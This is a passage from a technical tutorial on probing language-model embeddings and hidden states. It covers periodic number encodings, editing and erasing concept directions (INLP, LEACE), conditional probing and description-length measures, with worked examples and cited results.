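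The second half of Fu and colleagues' Theorem 1 uses this construction to prove that power at period T can be arbitrarily large while a linear probe performs arbitrarily close to chance. The second table has no visible spike at period 10 because the neighbouring frequencies are about as strong. But the classes can overlap heavily even when a spike is visible. With 1,000 numbers, nine frequencies belong to the period-10 pattern and 990 others don't. If each of the nine has ten times the power of each of the others, the plot shows clear spikes, but the between-class scatter is only 90/(90 + 990), or about 8%, of the total.

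When there is no power at period T, all the class averages coincide, and logistic regression learns nothing from the training data. A linear boundary can still beat guessing, so the first half of the theorem, which rules this out for every linear probe, is too strong. For example, if the even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 and the odd ones at 1, 1 and −2, both averages are 0, but a cut at 0 classifies four of the six correctly.

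Real vectors have many coordinates, so a probe can look for a direction with high between-class scatter and low within-class scatter, as discriminant analysis does. The LSTM's best ratio of between-class to within-class scatter was about a hundredth of the Transformer's. Its within-class scatter was also uneven, with about 8,600 times as much variance in the most variable direction as in the least. Residual connections reduced that figure to about 1,000. With 1,024 dimensions, a linear probe can still fit the training numbers, so the overlap between classes causes errors on held-out numbers.

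### What makes the remainders readable

Fu and colleagues retrained the Transformer on altered versions of the text, or with limits on which tokens it could use together. The spikes remained after every change, but some changes lowered the probe scores.

| Change | κ, last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| At most 8 numbers in each separate stretch of text | 77% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72% |
| At most 2 numbers in each stretch | 53% |
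| Context of 8 tokens | 52% |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47% |
| At most 1 number in each stretch | 45% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 41% |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 29% |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

The random draws kept only each number's overall frequency, so frequency alone is enough to produce the spikes. To make last digits readable, the model needs to learn which words occur near which numbers, and seeing several numbers together also helps. Word2vec, trained on the same text, scored 29%.

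The unaltered Transformer also provides a real example of the problem with multiples of 5. The five-class probe for the remainder after division by 5 had a κ of only 63.5% (71% accuracy), although the ten-class probe predicted the last digit with 87% accuracy. The last digit determines the remainder, so the same vectors support at least 87% accuracy on the remainder too. The five-class probe missed much of this information, as one would expect if the period-10 circle is clearer than the period-5 one.

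In eight finished models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, κ was at least 98% for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Remainders after division by 7 were much harder to classify. DeepSeek-V3 reached 84%, but the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored −7%, slightly worse than guessing. Yet the sinusoidal probe recovered 99.6% of numbers exactly from that same Llama model. A researcher could divide the recovered number by 7 and get the remainder right at least 99.6% of the time. The vectors therefore contain information about the remainder, but in this procedure the researcher does the division.

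Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits and spanned several tokens, each output token was a sum modulo 1,000, and probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number was a single token, their scores stayed near chance. Training in base 15 made remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 readable, while training in base 16 produced no readable remainders.

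### What to try before reporting a concept absent

The checks below run roughly from cheap to expensive.

1. Run the same code on a property that other studies have found in similar vectors, such as the first letter for city tokens or the last digit for numbers. If that fails too, the fault is probably in the extraction or the training.
2. Check a sample of labels by hand and plot accuracy against the number of training tokens.
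3. If the probe is a regression, replace it with a classifier that has one weight vector per value.
4. If the concept has a natural order, look for waves. *Arithmetic in the Wild* did this on Llama's hidden states.
5. Try a probe that can multiply two projections of the vector, then a small MLP.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) searched for waves by training two linear probes for every period from 1 to 150, one to predict the sine of a sum and the other its cosine. The probes fit notably well at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The same search works on token vectors if the researcher chooses the period using only the training folds.

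*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to try products before an MLP. A model's coordinates are partly arbitrary, because two models can give identical outputs while their final hidden states differ by an invertible linear map and a shift. A family of probes should therefore be able to produce the same scores in either set of coordinates. Lee and Kondor prove that the only families of limited size with this property are polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and the next step is degree 2, which includes the squaring that solved the circle example.

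A full degree-2 probe on 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients, far too many to fit on 480 tokens. A probe with a linear part and one product of two projections has about 12,300. On a task that required combining information from two tokens, this smaller probe had an AUC 17 to 20 points higher than a linear probe's in Pythia models of several sizes.

### Keeping a flexible probe honest

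A high score from a more flexible probe can be misleading. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example from chemistry models. The study removed everything about a material's composition that a linear function could predict, then probed the remainder for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression explained none of the variation, as intended. Gradient-boosted trees, a much more flexible method, explained 68% to 95% of it by reconstructing the composition from nonlinear traces. A researcher who assumed the remainder held no information about composition would have misread that score.

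Controls help if they use the same flexible probe as the main test. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained MLPs on hidden states for 12 tasks in six models. The MLPs recovered five of ten cases that a readout through the model's own output matrix had missed. The paper also rejected six apparent successes as false positives, using a control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang. For token vectors, the appropriate control is to train the same MLP on labels shuffled within surface groups.

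A probe may also compute the concept itself rather than reading it from the model, which is worth checking. Sun and colleagues found that probes could recover the correct digit of a sum even when Gemma's answer was wrong, but this might only mean that the probes had learned to add. To test this, they trained MLPs on layer 5 to recover the digits of the two numbers being added, with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes could add, they should also have been able to predict the sum from layer 5, but they could do so only from much later layers. Those layers therefore probably contained at least partial information about the result.

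The researcher should choose the type of probe in the same way as the penalty, using only the training tokens, and report the types that failed. If they all fail, the researcher should still report a margin of error. An accuracy of 50% on 120 balanced tokens is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 59%, so the researcher can conclude only that none of the probes tried is likely to exceed 59% with the number of training tokens used.

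## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

As the first section explained, a probe can decode a concept even if the model doesn't use it. Training a probe involves only vectors and labels, so the result doesn't depend on what the model's layers do with those vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that later layers may ignore the property altogether.

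A researcher can test whether the model uses what the probe finds by editing a token's vector and comparing the model's answers before and after the edit. If the model depends on the city component of " Boston", removing that component should make it worse at saying whether Boston is a city, but no worse at spelling the word.

### Subtracting a probe direction

The basic edit subtracts the part of a token vector x that lies along the probe direction w:

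x′ = x − k(x·w)w/‖w‖²

The number k sets how much to subtract. Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives x′·w = (1 − k)(x·w). When k = 1, the edited vector has no component along w. When k = 2, the component keeps its size but changes sign, which reflects the vector across the plane perpendicular to w. Larger values of k make this reversed component larger.

In the toy table from the first section, Oslo is (0.3, −0.8, 0.4) and the city probe has w = (0, −1, 1) and b = −1. Here x·w = 1.2 and ‖w‖² = 2, so each unit of k subtracts 0.6 × (0, −1, 1).

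| k | Edited vector | x′·w | Probe score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, −0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 1 | (0.3, −0.2, −0.2) | 0 | −1.0 | 0.41 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.4, −0.8) | −1.2 | −2.2 | 0.94 |
| 5 | (0.3, 2.2, −2.6) | −4.8 | −5.8 | 3.42 |

The first coordinate stays at 0.3 throughout. If the model's next layer used only that coordinate, none of these edits would change the output, even though the probe no longer classifies Oslo as a city. Conversely, if the model used the second coordinate for something unrelated to cities, the edits would change the output, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that the model uses the concept.

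### Removing first letters in GPT-J

Watkins and Bloom made these edits with their 26 first-letter probes for GPT-J, subtracting the "P" direction from the embedding of " peace", for example. For each of 1,052 random tokens, they put the edited vector into a prompt that gave two solved examples and then asked for the token's first letter. For all 46,893 tokens made up of English letters, they also checked whether the probe direction most similar to the edited vector still gave the right letter.

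| k | Wrong letter from the most similar direction | Wrong letter from GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 25.6% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 25.2% |

(GPT-J's 3.3% comes from a separate, larger sample.)

Removing the probe's direction hardly affected GPT-J, which still named the right letter for about 94.5% of tokens. The probes no longer detected the letter, because all 26 have a negative bias and so give a negative score to a token with x·w = 0.

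The comparison between directions explains part of this. A token vector tends to point very slightly towards its own letter's direction and away from most of the others, so when the edit sets the right letter's similarity to zero, that is often still the highest of the 26 values. Reflection makes the right letter's similarity negative. The comparison then almost always picks the wrong letter, but GPT-J was still right for three quarters of the tokens.

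GPT-J's wrong answers tended to be other letters from the same token. At k = 1, half of them were the token's second letter. At k = 2, 91% were some other letter of the token, most often the second. For a word with six different letters, a wrong letter chosen at random would be in the word only 20% of the time. The edit therefore seems to have weakened the first letter's lead over the token's other letters without destroying the spelling information as a whole.

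Watkins and Bloom then tried values of k up to 29. GPT-J's answer changed from "H" to "A" for " hatred" at k = 2 and from "C" to "R" for " car" at k = 17, but its answer for " contact" was still "C" at k = 29. At the smallest k that produced a wrong answer, the answer was the token's second letter for 41.7% of tokens, the third for 24.3% and the fourth for 10.7%. It was a letter that was not in the token for only 13.7%.

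On average, the most similar direction stopped giving the right letter at k = 1.14, while GPT-J typically kept giving it until k was about four times as large. Watkins and Bloom conclude that GPT-J uses similarity to these directions but must also use other mechanisms.

### Adding a new first letter

Adding a direction is a stricter test than removing one, because the researcher can predict which answer should appear. Watkins and Bloom took 100 tokens, chose three wrong letters for each, and in separate trials added 0.005 times each letter's probe weights to the token's vector. GPT-J then output the chosen letter in 94% of the 300 trials.

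In the 18 failures, the model gave the original letter. Sixteen of them involved Q, X, Y or Z, whose probes have the shortest weight vectors, so the same multiplier produced a smaller push. Rescaling the weights so that every push had the same length raised the success rate to 98%.

The length of the push mattered a great deal:

| Length of the push | GPT-J names the new letter | GPT-J's definition of the word |
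|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | almost never | usually as good as before |
| 0.61 | 98% | sometimes drifts |
| 1.21 | about 100% | often unrelated to the word |

These results are the best evidence that GPT-J can use the directions. General damage to the vector might stop GPT-J from answering that " body" begins with "b", but it wouldn't make GPT-J answer "M" when the researcher adds the "M" direction and "O" when she adds the "O" direction.

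These results are weaker evidence about how GPT-J handles ordinary tokens. GPT-J's token vectors have a length of about 2, so a push of 0.61 gives a cosine similarity of about 0.29 with the new letter's direction, far higher than tokens normally have with any letter's direction.

The same figures may explain why removing the direction had so little effect. If a token's cosine similarity with its own letter's direction is 0.05, removing the direction moves the vector by only 0.1, and even with k = 5 it moves by 0.5.

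### Did the words keep their meaning?

To check that they hadn't simply broken the vectors, Watkins and Bloom asked GPT-J to define the edited tokens. At k = 10, it still defined " hatred" as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility toward someone or something", although it had begun to get the first letter wrong at a much smaller k. At k = 20 the definition was circular, and at k = 40 it was "a person who is not a member of a particular group".

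In almost all of the 189 words tested, the meaning survived well past the point where the first letter was lost. The test included only words for which the edit made GPT-J name the second letter, so the result may be less clear for other tokens.

By k = 100, the model gave nearly every word one of a few stock definitions, such as group membership, small round objects or making holes. Pushing a token far enough in any random direction produced the same definitions, so the loss of meaning had nothing to do with spelling. The cause seemed to be the vector's distance from the mean of all the token vectors. The most distant real token is 1.31 from the mean, while pushes of 1.21 moved tokens to distances of about 1.5 to 1.7.

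However, a normal distance from the mean is not enough to give a vector a meaning. *Mapping the semantic void* sampled random points at various distances and found that GPT-J mostly gave the stock definitions even at a distance of about 1, where nearly all real tokens lie.

### Redundant encoding

GPT-J can still name a letter after that letter's direction is removed from the vector, possibly because other directions or a nonlinear pattern carry the same information. Alternatively, the edited vector may still identify the token, which would let later layers retrieve its spelling without any letter information in the vector.

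Training a new probe on the edited vectors tests whether other directions carry the concept. The researcher has to edit every token in the same way, because if only the city tokens lose their component along w, x·w is exactly zero for all of them, and a flexible probe can recognise them by that value.

Researchers who tried to remove gender from word vectors ran into the same redundancy. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, worked with word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and used the main direction of variation among these differences as the gender direction g. Then they made two edits:

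1. Neutralise: remove g from words that should have no gender, such as "nurse", and rescale each vector to length 1. This is the edit above with k = 1.
2. Equalise: make pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical except for opposite components along g.

For example, let the gender direction be g = (1, 0, 0), and let the pair be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Both words get the pair's average in the last two coordinates, (0.8, 0.3). Their first coordinates become +0.52 and −0.52, which makes both vectors length 1 again. A neutralised word such as "babysit" has a first coordinate of 0, so it is now equally close to both.

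These edits worked well by the study's own measures. Crowd workers judged 19% of 150 automatically generated she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the edits and 6% after. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to …" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word vectors changed by less than half a point.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that most of the gender information remained after the edit. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender component, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. It recovered the original gender association of 88.9% of the edited vectors, compared with 98.3% before the edit. Sorting the edited vectors of the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters, without labels, reproduced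 the male and female groups with 92.5% accuracy.

Deleting one direction out of 300 barely changes which words are close together. If two words each have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with g, removing g lowers their dot product by only 0.04. "Nurse" loses its link to "she" but stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and a classifier can use those neighbours.

### Removing directions until no probe works

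Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed repeating the removal with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier, removes the classifier's direction from all the vectors, and repeats both steps on what is left until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

"Null It Out: Guarding Protected Attributes by Iterative Nullspace Projection" tests its method on GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-associated, 7,500 female-associated and 7,500 neutral words. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then removes the direction it learned from the vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two genders apart fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Removing learned directions also erased more gender information than removing hand-picked ones. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing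 the differences between ten gendered pairs such as "woman" and "man".

But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. The share of gendered words among a profession's nearest neighbours also still correlated strongly with that profession's original bias, at 0.73 compared with 0.85 before.

Removing one direction is often not enough, as the earlier example of two correlated coordinates shows. In that example, only the first coordinate differed on average between cities and other tokens. Removing the LDA direction, (1, −0.9), shrinks the gap between the class averages from (1, 0) to about (0.45, 0.50), but a new linear probe can still reach about 60% accuracy.

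Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), makes the class means equal, and no linear probe can then separate these two classes better than guessing. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on gender. Projecting out the difference of means once protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of random words less.

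### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes cannot use a concept if its classes all have the same average vector, and that they always can if the averages differ. The first part holds because a linear probe's average score for a class is its score at the class average. For any convex loss, including those of logistic regression and support vector machines, the average loss in a class is at least the loss at that average score. So when the class averages are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that gives every token the same score.

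Many edits make the averages equal. The LEACE method (least-squares concept erasure) finds the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance. For two classes, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ)/(w·δ)]δ

where μ is the mean of all the vectors, δ is the difference between the class averages and w is the LDA direction. The edit measures how much of the concept a vector contains with the direction that classifies best, but subtracts it along the difference of means.

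In the example, δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, −0.9). With coordinates measured from the mean, LEACE replaces x₁ with 0.9x₂, its best linear prediction from x₂. Deleting the first coordinate would also prevent a linear probe from detecting the concept, but it would change the vectors more. With classes of equal size, the average squared distance is 1.25 for deletion and 0.44 for LEACE.

The guarantee has several limits:

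- It covers only linear probes. An MLP may still recover the concept.
- It concerns the loss, not accuracy. As the example of odd and even numbers with equal averages showed, a well-placed boundary can still classify more than half of the points correctly.
- It holds exactly only for the vectors used to calculate the edit. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a probe at chance on those vectors is true by construction, so it is no evidence about new ones.
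- It applies to the whole dataset, not to parts of it. He and colleagues used LEACE to remove signs of a chest tube from vectors for chest X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube.

After the edit, a probe trained on token vectors from the whole vocabulary may no longer detect "city", while one trained only on capitalised names still can. The researcher should therefore train a new probe within each such group, on tokens that were not used to calculate the edit.

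### What happened when researchers removed parts of speech

An earlier study, *Amnesic Probing* (2020), used INLP to remove properties such as part of speech from BERT's hidden states and measured how much worse the model predicted words. It found that a property a probe reads easily may matter little for the predictions. But INLP removes too much from the hidden states. When *LEACE* repeated the experiment, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left part of speech readable, while LEACE needed to delete only 17.

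The smaller edit had a mild effect on BERT's predictions up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Linear probes predict part of speech best at earlier layers, so the layer with the best probe score was not the one where removing the property did the most harm.

*LEACE* also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models and measured their prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, but it stayed at 0.69 when the study removed the same number of random directions. This is good evidence that the model uses part-of-speech information. An alternative method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the error to 3.24, so using only that method would have greatly overestimated the effect.

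Even LEACE may do damage beyond removing the concept. Using it to remove part-of-speech information from Pythia-12B raised the error from 0.62 to 3.20. A model that had lost only that information should do at least as well as predicting from token frequencies alone, which gives an error of 2.66.

### More evidence that probe accuracy and use differ

The clearest cases of a model failing to use information come from questions it gets wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on final-layer hidden states from trials where a model chose the wrong candidate. In one test with about 50 candidates, the probe found the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times as often as chance.

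A poor probe score also does not prove that a vector is unimportant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions changed the model's answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at those positions, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

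Tiwari and colleagues measured how much the features a true/false probe relies on overlap with those that drive Gemma 2 9B's answers. They broke the probe direction down into features and ranked these by alignment with the probe and, separately, by influence on the model's answer. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Deleting the shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones.

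Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation for why probe directions can be poor at controlling a model's output. They studied hidden states in four models using 50 concepts and found that the output responds mainly to movement along a few dozen directions, about 1% of the total, which vary with the text. A probe can pick up predictive patterns in any direction, including those that barely affect the output.

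Moving a hidden state a fixed distance along a probe direction affected the output 38% more than moving it in a random direction, and moving it along the difference of means affected the output 90% more. This fits the earlier point that a classifier's weights partly serve to cancel noise.

When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the 128 most influential directions, classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The median steering score, which measures both how well the model's text is moved towards a concept and how fluent it is, rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model. The same direction could still promote a concept in one text and suppress it in another. An edit to a token vector therefore needs testing in many prompts, even though the vector is the same in all of them.

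### Controls for an edit

Almost any large change to a vector makes a model worse at something, so the researcher needs to compare the edit with edits along random directions that move the vector the same distance. Using the same k for a random direction usually makes the change too small. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector of length 2 has a component of only about 0.03 along a typical random direction, so k = 2 would move it by about 0.06.

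Watkins and Bloom's tests with random directions were about definitions. The corresponding test for first letters is to move each token's embedding the same distance in a random direction and ask GPT-J for the token's first letter.

Random directions are still a lenient comparison, since Shafran and Geva found that even ordinary probe directions affect the output more. A stricter control uses directions from probes for unrelated concepts, or for false concepts made by shuffling labels within surface groups. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) used a related control: it removed a direction that had failed the study's validation test. If that changed the model's behaviour, the removal method would be causing general damage. The study also ran the edited and unedited versions through the same code, so that only the edit differed.

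The researcher also needs to test the edit on tasks that don't involve the concept. For cities, they could ask the model whether the token names a city, what its first letter is, and what word it is. Suppose removing the city direction raises errors on the city question from 3% to 30%, while equally large edits for false concepts raise them to 12%. About 18 percentage points of the increase are then specific to the city direction. If errors on first letters rise just as much, those 18 points could reflect general damage instead.

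In a tied model, the edit should apply only to the vector that enters the first layer. Changing the shared table would also change the token's score as a possible next token, which alone might change the answers.

Finally, the edited vector should remain similar to those the model received in training. Instead of choosing k, the researcher can set the component along w to a value t that is typical of tokens without the concept:

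x′ = x + (t − x·w)w/‖w‖²

In the toy table, the token "table" has x·w = −0.4. Giving Oslo that value changes its vector to (0.3, 0, −0.4), which corresponds to k = 1.33. The researcher should check that the edited vector's distance from the mean is within the range for real tokens, and that its nearest neighbour in E is still the original token. A random point can pass the distance check and still be meaningless as input to the model, but it would be unlikely to pass both checks.

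## How this compares with other ways of probing a model

A linear probe of the token embedding matrix E can only test for concepts that belong to single tokens, such as "city". It can't test whether a word is the subject of a sentence, because "dog" has the same row in E whether it is the subject, as in "The dog bit the man", or the object, as in "The man bit the dog". Truth also depends on how words combine. Researchers have to probe the hidden states for such concepts. Even for concepts that do belong to single tokens, another method is sometimes a better choice.

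### Probing hidden states

A hidden-state probe has weights and a bias like any linear probe, but each example is a word or a text in context. The researcher runs the text through the model and records the vector at a chosen layer and position. For a concept that applies to a whole sentence, the researcher usually takes the vector at the last token or averages the vectors across all tokens.

A probe can identify grammatical relations more accurately when word vectors include context. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained a small neural network to name the grammatical relation between two words in a sentence from their vectors. The network was right 80.9% of the time with ELMo's fixed word vectors and 94.0% with vectors from the first contextual layer. When they replaced the contextual layers' weights with random ones, the accuracy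 was still 90.3%. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from simply mixing in the surrounding words.

A hidden state can also contain information about words at other positions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used linear probes to identify a sentence's subject, verb and object from the last-layer hidden state at the full stop. The full stop's row in E is the same after every sentence, so it can't contain that information.

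Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, probed for four sentence constructions:

- resultative ("She painted the wall red")
- caused motion ("He pushed the cart into the garage")
- ditransitive ("She gave him a book")
- "way" ("He fought his way to the top")

They collected 200 sentences of each kind from fiction and trained linear support vector machines on the hidden state of one word at a time, such as the subject or the verb. In layer 1, accuracy was near the 25% expected from guessing. In layer 2 it rose above 90% for every position they tested and stayed there up to layer 12.

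25% is too low a baseline because every "way" sentence contains the word "way". A rule that looks for that word and otherwise guesses among the other three constructions would get all 200 "way" sentences right and about 200 of the other 600, or 50% overall. BERT's layers mix information between positions, so a probe on the subject could use the same clue. The low scores in layer 1 are also puzzling, because a verb like "gave" suggests a ditransitive sentence, so a probe on the verb should beat 25% without any context. Liu and Wu report no control to separate the construction from the words in it.

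Abdelwahab and colleagues made this kind of comparison for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Their datasets each contain between 8,296 and 15,350 short texts. To keep style from revealing the label, they had GPT-4o write one text with the concept and one without it, both following the structure of the same sentence from a book. A linear probe for ambition on the last token's hidden state in Llama 3 8B was 91% accurate at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. When they reduced the layer-32 states to 80 dimensions, accuracy was still 88%.

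With vectors taken straight from E, accuracy was about 50% using the last token and 87% using the average of all the tokens in the text, so most of what the probe needed to detect ambition in a short text was in the choice of words. Averaging stopped working in longer texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues wrote 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences involved the concept. The output of a probe on the current word's hidden state rose in those two sentences and fell afterwards, but a probe on the running average of hidden states did not show this pattern. The accuracy figures may be slightly high because the same model wrote the training and test texts from the same prompts.

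The choice of layer also matters. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* trained a linear map for each layer from hidden states to the space of E, then picked the row of E closest in direction to the mapped state. Accuracy was lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes for the dictionary form were 80% to 100% accurate in early layers and became less accurate with depth, while probes for inflection stayed at about 90% to 100% throughout. In Turkish, accuracy on dictionary forms fell from 95% to 25%.

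They also ran Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word form a random label. Probes did nearly as well on this task as on dictionary forms, so the high early scores may come largely from memorising words. Such memorisation is the main form of leakage to check for when probing hidden states.

### Conditional probing

A later layer may gain new information about a concept found in E while losing some that was in the token vectors. Subtracting the accuracy of a probe on E from that of a probe on the later layer can therefore be a misleading way to measure what the layer adds.

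Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both vectors at once. If B is the token vector and φ the hidden state, the layer's contribution is

Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is the probe's performance on test data, the square brackets mean the two vectors are joined end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros that replaces the hidden state.

For example, suppose that out of 100 words, 90 have only one possible part of speech each and 10 can be a noun or a verb. A probe on the token vectors gets the 90 right and half of the 10, for 95%. Suppose also that a layer stores only the part of speech of the 10 ambiguous words. A probe on that layer gets those 10 right and perhaps 20 of the others by guessing, for 30%. Subtracting the first accuracy from the second gives −65 points, as if the layer were useless. But a probe on both vectors gets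 all 100 right, so the layer adds 5 points.

The effect in ELMo was smaller but in the same direction. Measured by subtraction, the first contextual layer provided 0.20 bits more information about part of speech than the fixed word vectors, and the second provided 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the second layer's deficit relative to the first was information that the word vectors could still supply. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information missing from the token vectors lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction had indicated. For names and sentiment, the two methods gave the same pattern across layers.

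Hewitt and colleagues also respond to the argument by Pimentel and colleagues that a hidden state can't contain more information than the sentence it came from. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but is useless without the key. Hewitt and colleagues therefore count only the information that a chosen type of probe, such as a linear one, can extract. Under that measure, a layer can add information by making it easier to extract.

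The method could also improve the surface baseline used earlier for the city probe. If B holds the surface features, such as capitalisation, length and frequency, and φ is the token vector, the formula measures what the vector adds to those features. Training separate probes on the features and the vectors, then subtracting the first result from the second, would understate what the vectors add if they encoded the surface features imperfectly.

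### MLP probes

An MLP can use the same token vectors and labels as a linear probe. It is a better choice than a linear probe when the concept has a curved shape or depends on a combination of directions, as with multiples of 5 on the digit circle. If the researcher can guess the shape, a specialised probe, such as the sinusoidal one for numbers, is easier to interpret than an MLP.

For many concepts, an MLP probe performs only slightly better than a linear one. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) probed hidden states for whether medical statements were true. The average AUC was 0.741 for linear probes and 0.763 for MLPs. The MLP's confidence interval was entirely above the linear probe's in only one of 16 combinations of model and writing style.

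On hidden states, some of an MLP's gain over a linear probe may come from memorising labels. In Li and Subramani's experiments, MLPs were slightly more accurate than linear probes on dictionary forms, but they gained even more on random labels, much as Hewitt and Liang had found. Memorising labels doesn't help with new rows of E, so a higher held-out score is more convincing for E, although the MLP may still be computing the concept itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends using simple probes where possible and carefully checking any result that only an MLP achieves.

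### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even though one needed far more training data. Voita and Titov capture this difference by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has only the vectors.

Suppose Alice has the token vectors and their labels, and Bob has only the vectors. If both use the same probe and it gives the correct label probability p, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send Bob that label. That is 0.15 bits at p = 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5 and 3.32 bits at 0.1. Without a probe, each yes-or-no label takes 1 bit.

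Bob can't train a probe until he has some labels, so Alice sends them in blocks. After each block, both retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and use it for the next block. The invented figures below are for the 480 city training tokens and the embedding matrices of two models.

| Labels in block | Labels already sent | Model A, bits per label | Model A, bits | Model B, bits per label | Model B, bits |
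|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 30 | 1.00 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.80 | 24 | 1.00 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 0.60 | 36 | 0.95 | 57 |
| 120 | 120 | 0.45 | 54 | 0.75 | 90 |
| 240 | 240 | 0.35 | 84 | 0.35 | 84 |
| **Total: 480** | | | **228** | | **291** |

The probes do equally well on the last block, but encoding the labels takes 63 fewer bits with model A because its probe learns the concept from fewer tokens. Encoding random labels would take about 480 bits, or more if the probe is overconfident. As with any split, each word family has to stay within one block.

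This version is called the online code. Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels, so a complicated probe makes the message longer. They used it to repeat Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real and random parts of speech. On ELMo's fixed word vectors, a large MLP was 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so judging by accuracy alone, the vectors would seem to encode the random tags better. The code was shorter for the real tags, at 163,000 bits compared with 267,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order eight times, while ranking them by code length gave the right order every time.

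A probe trained on E with random labels already fails the held-out test, so description length isn't needed to rule it out. Description length is more useful for comparing models whose probes have similar accuracy. The comparison is fair only if the tokens, labels and block sizes are the same.

### Nearest neighbours and lines between opposites

Looking up nearest neighbours requires no training. The researcher picks a token such as " Boston", ranks the other rows of E by cosine similarity to its row, and reads the top of the list. If six of the ten nearest tokens are cities, the share of cities is 100 times higher than in the invented vocabulary as a whole. This is a good way to explore a matrix or examine a concept with too few tokens to train a probe.

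The weakness of nearest-neighbour search is that similarity combines everything the vectors encode. Other forms of the same word often fill the list, and a property like "dangerous" applies to words from very different neighbourhoods. Comparing hidden states by similarity has a similar problem. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* tested BERTScore, which compares texts this way. In 64% of cases, a text designed to share an article's wording without summarising it scored at least as high as the real summary.

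When a property is a matter of degree, projecting words onto a line between opposites often works better than a yes-or-no probe. *Semantic projection* (2018) defined a line for size, with words such as "large", "big" and "huge" at one end and "small", "little" and "tiny" at the other. It scored other words by their position along the line and compared the scores with people's ratings for 52 combinations of category and property. Using words from only one end gave worse results.

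Kozlowski and colleagues applied this method to E, as described in the first section, but had to drop 59 of the 360 words in their survey because those words weren't single tokens. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) kept all 360 by using hidden states from Llama models. The correlations with human ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for E. The models and scales were different, so the improvement may not be due to the hidden states.

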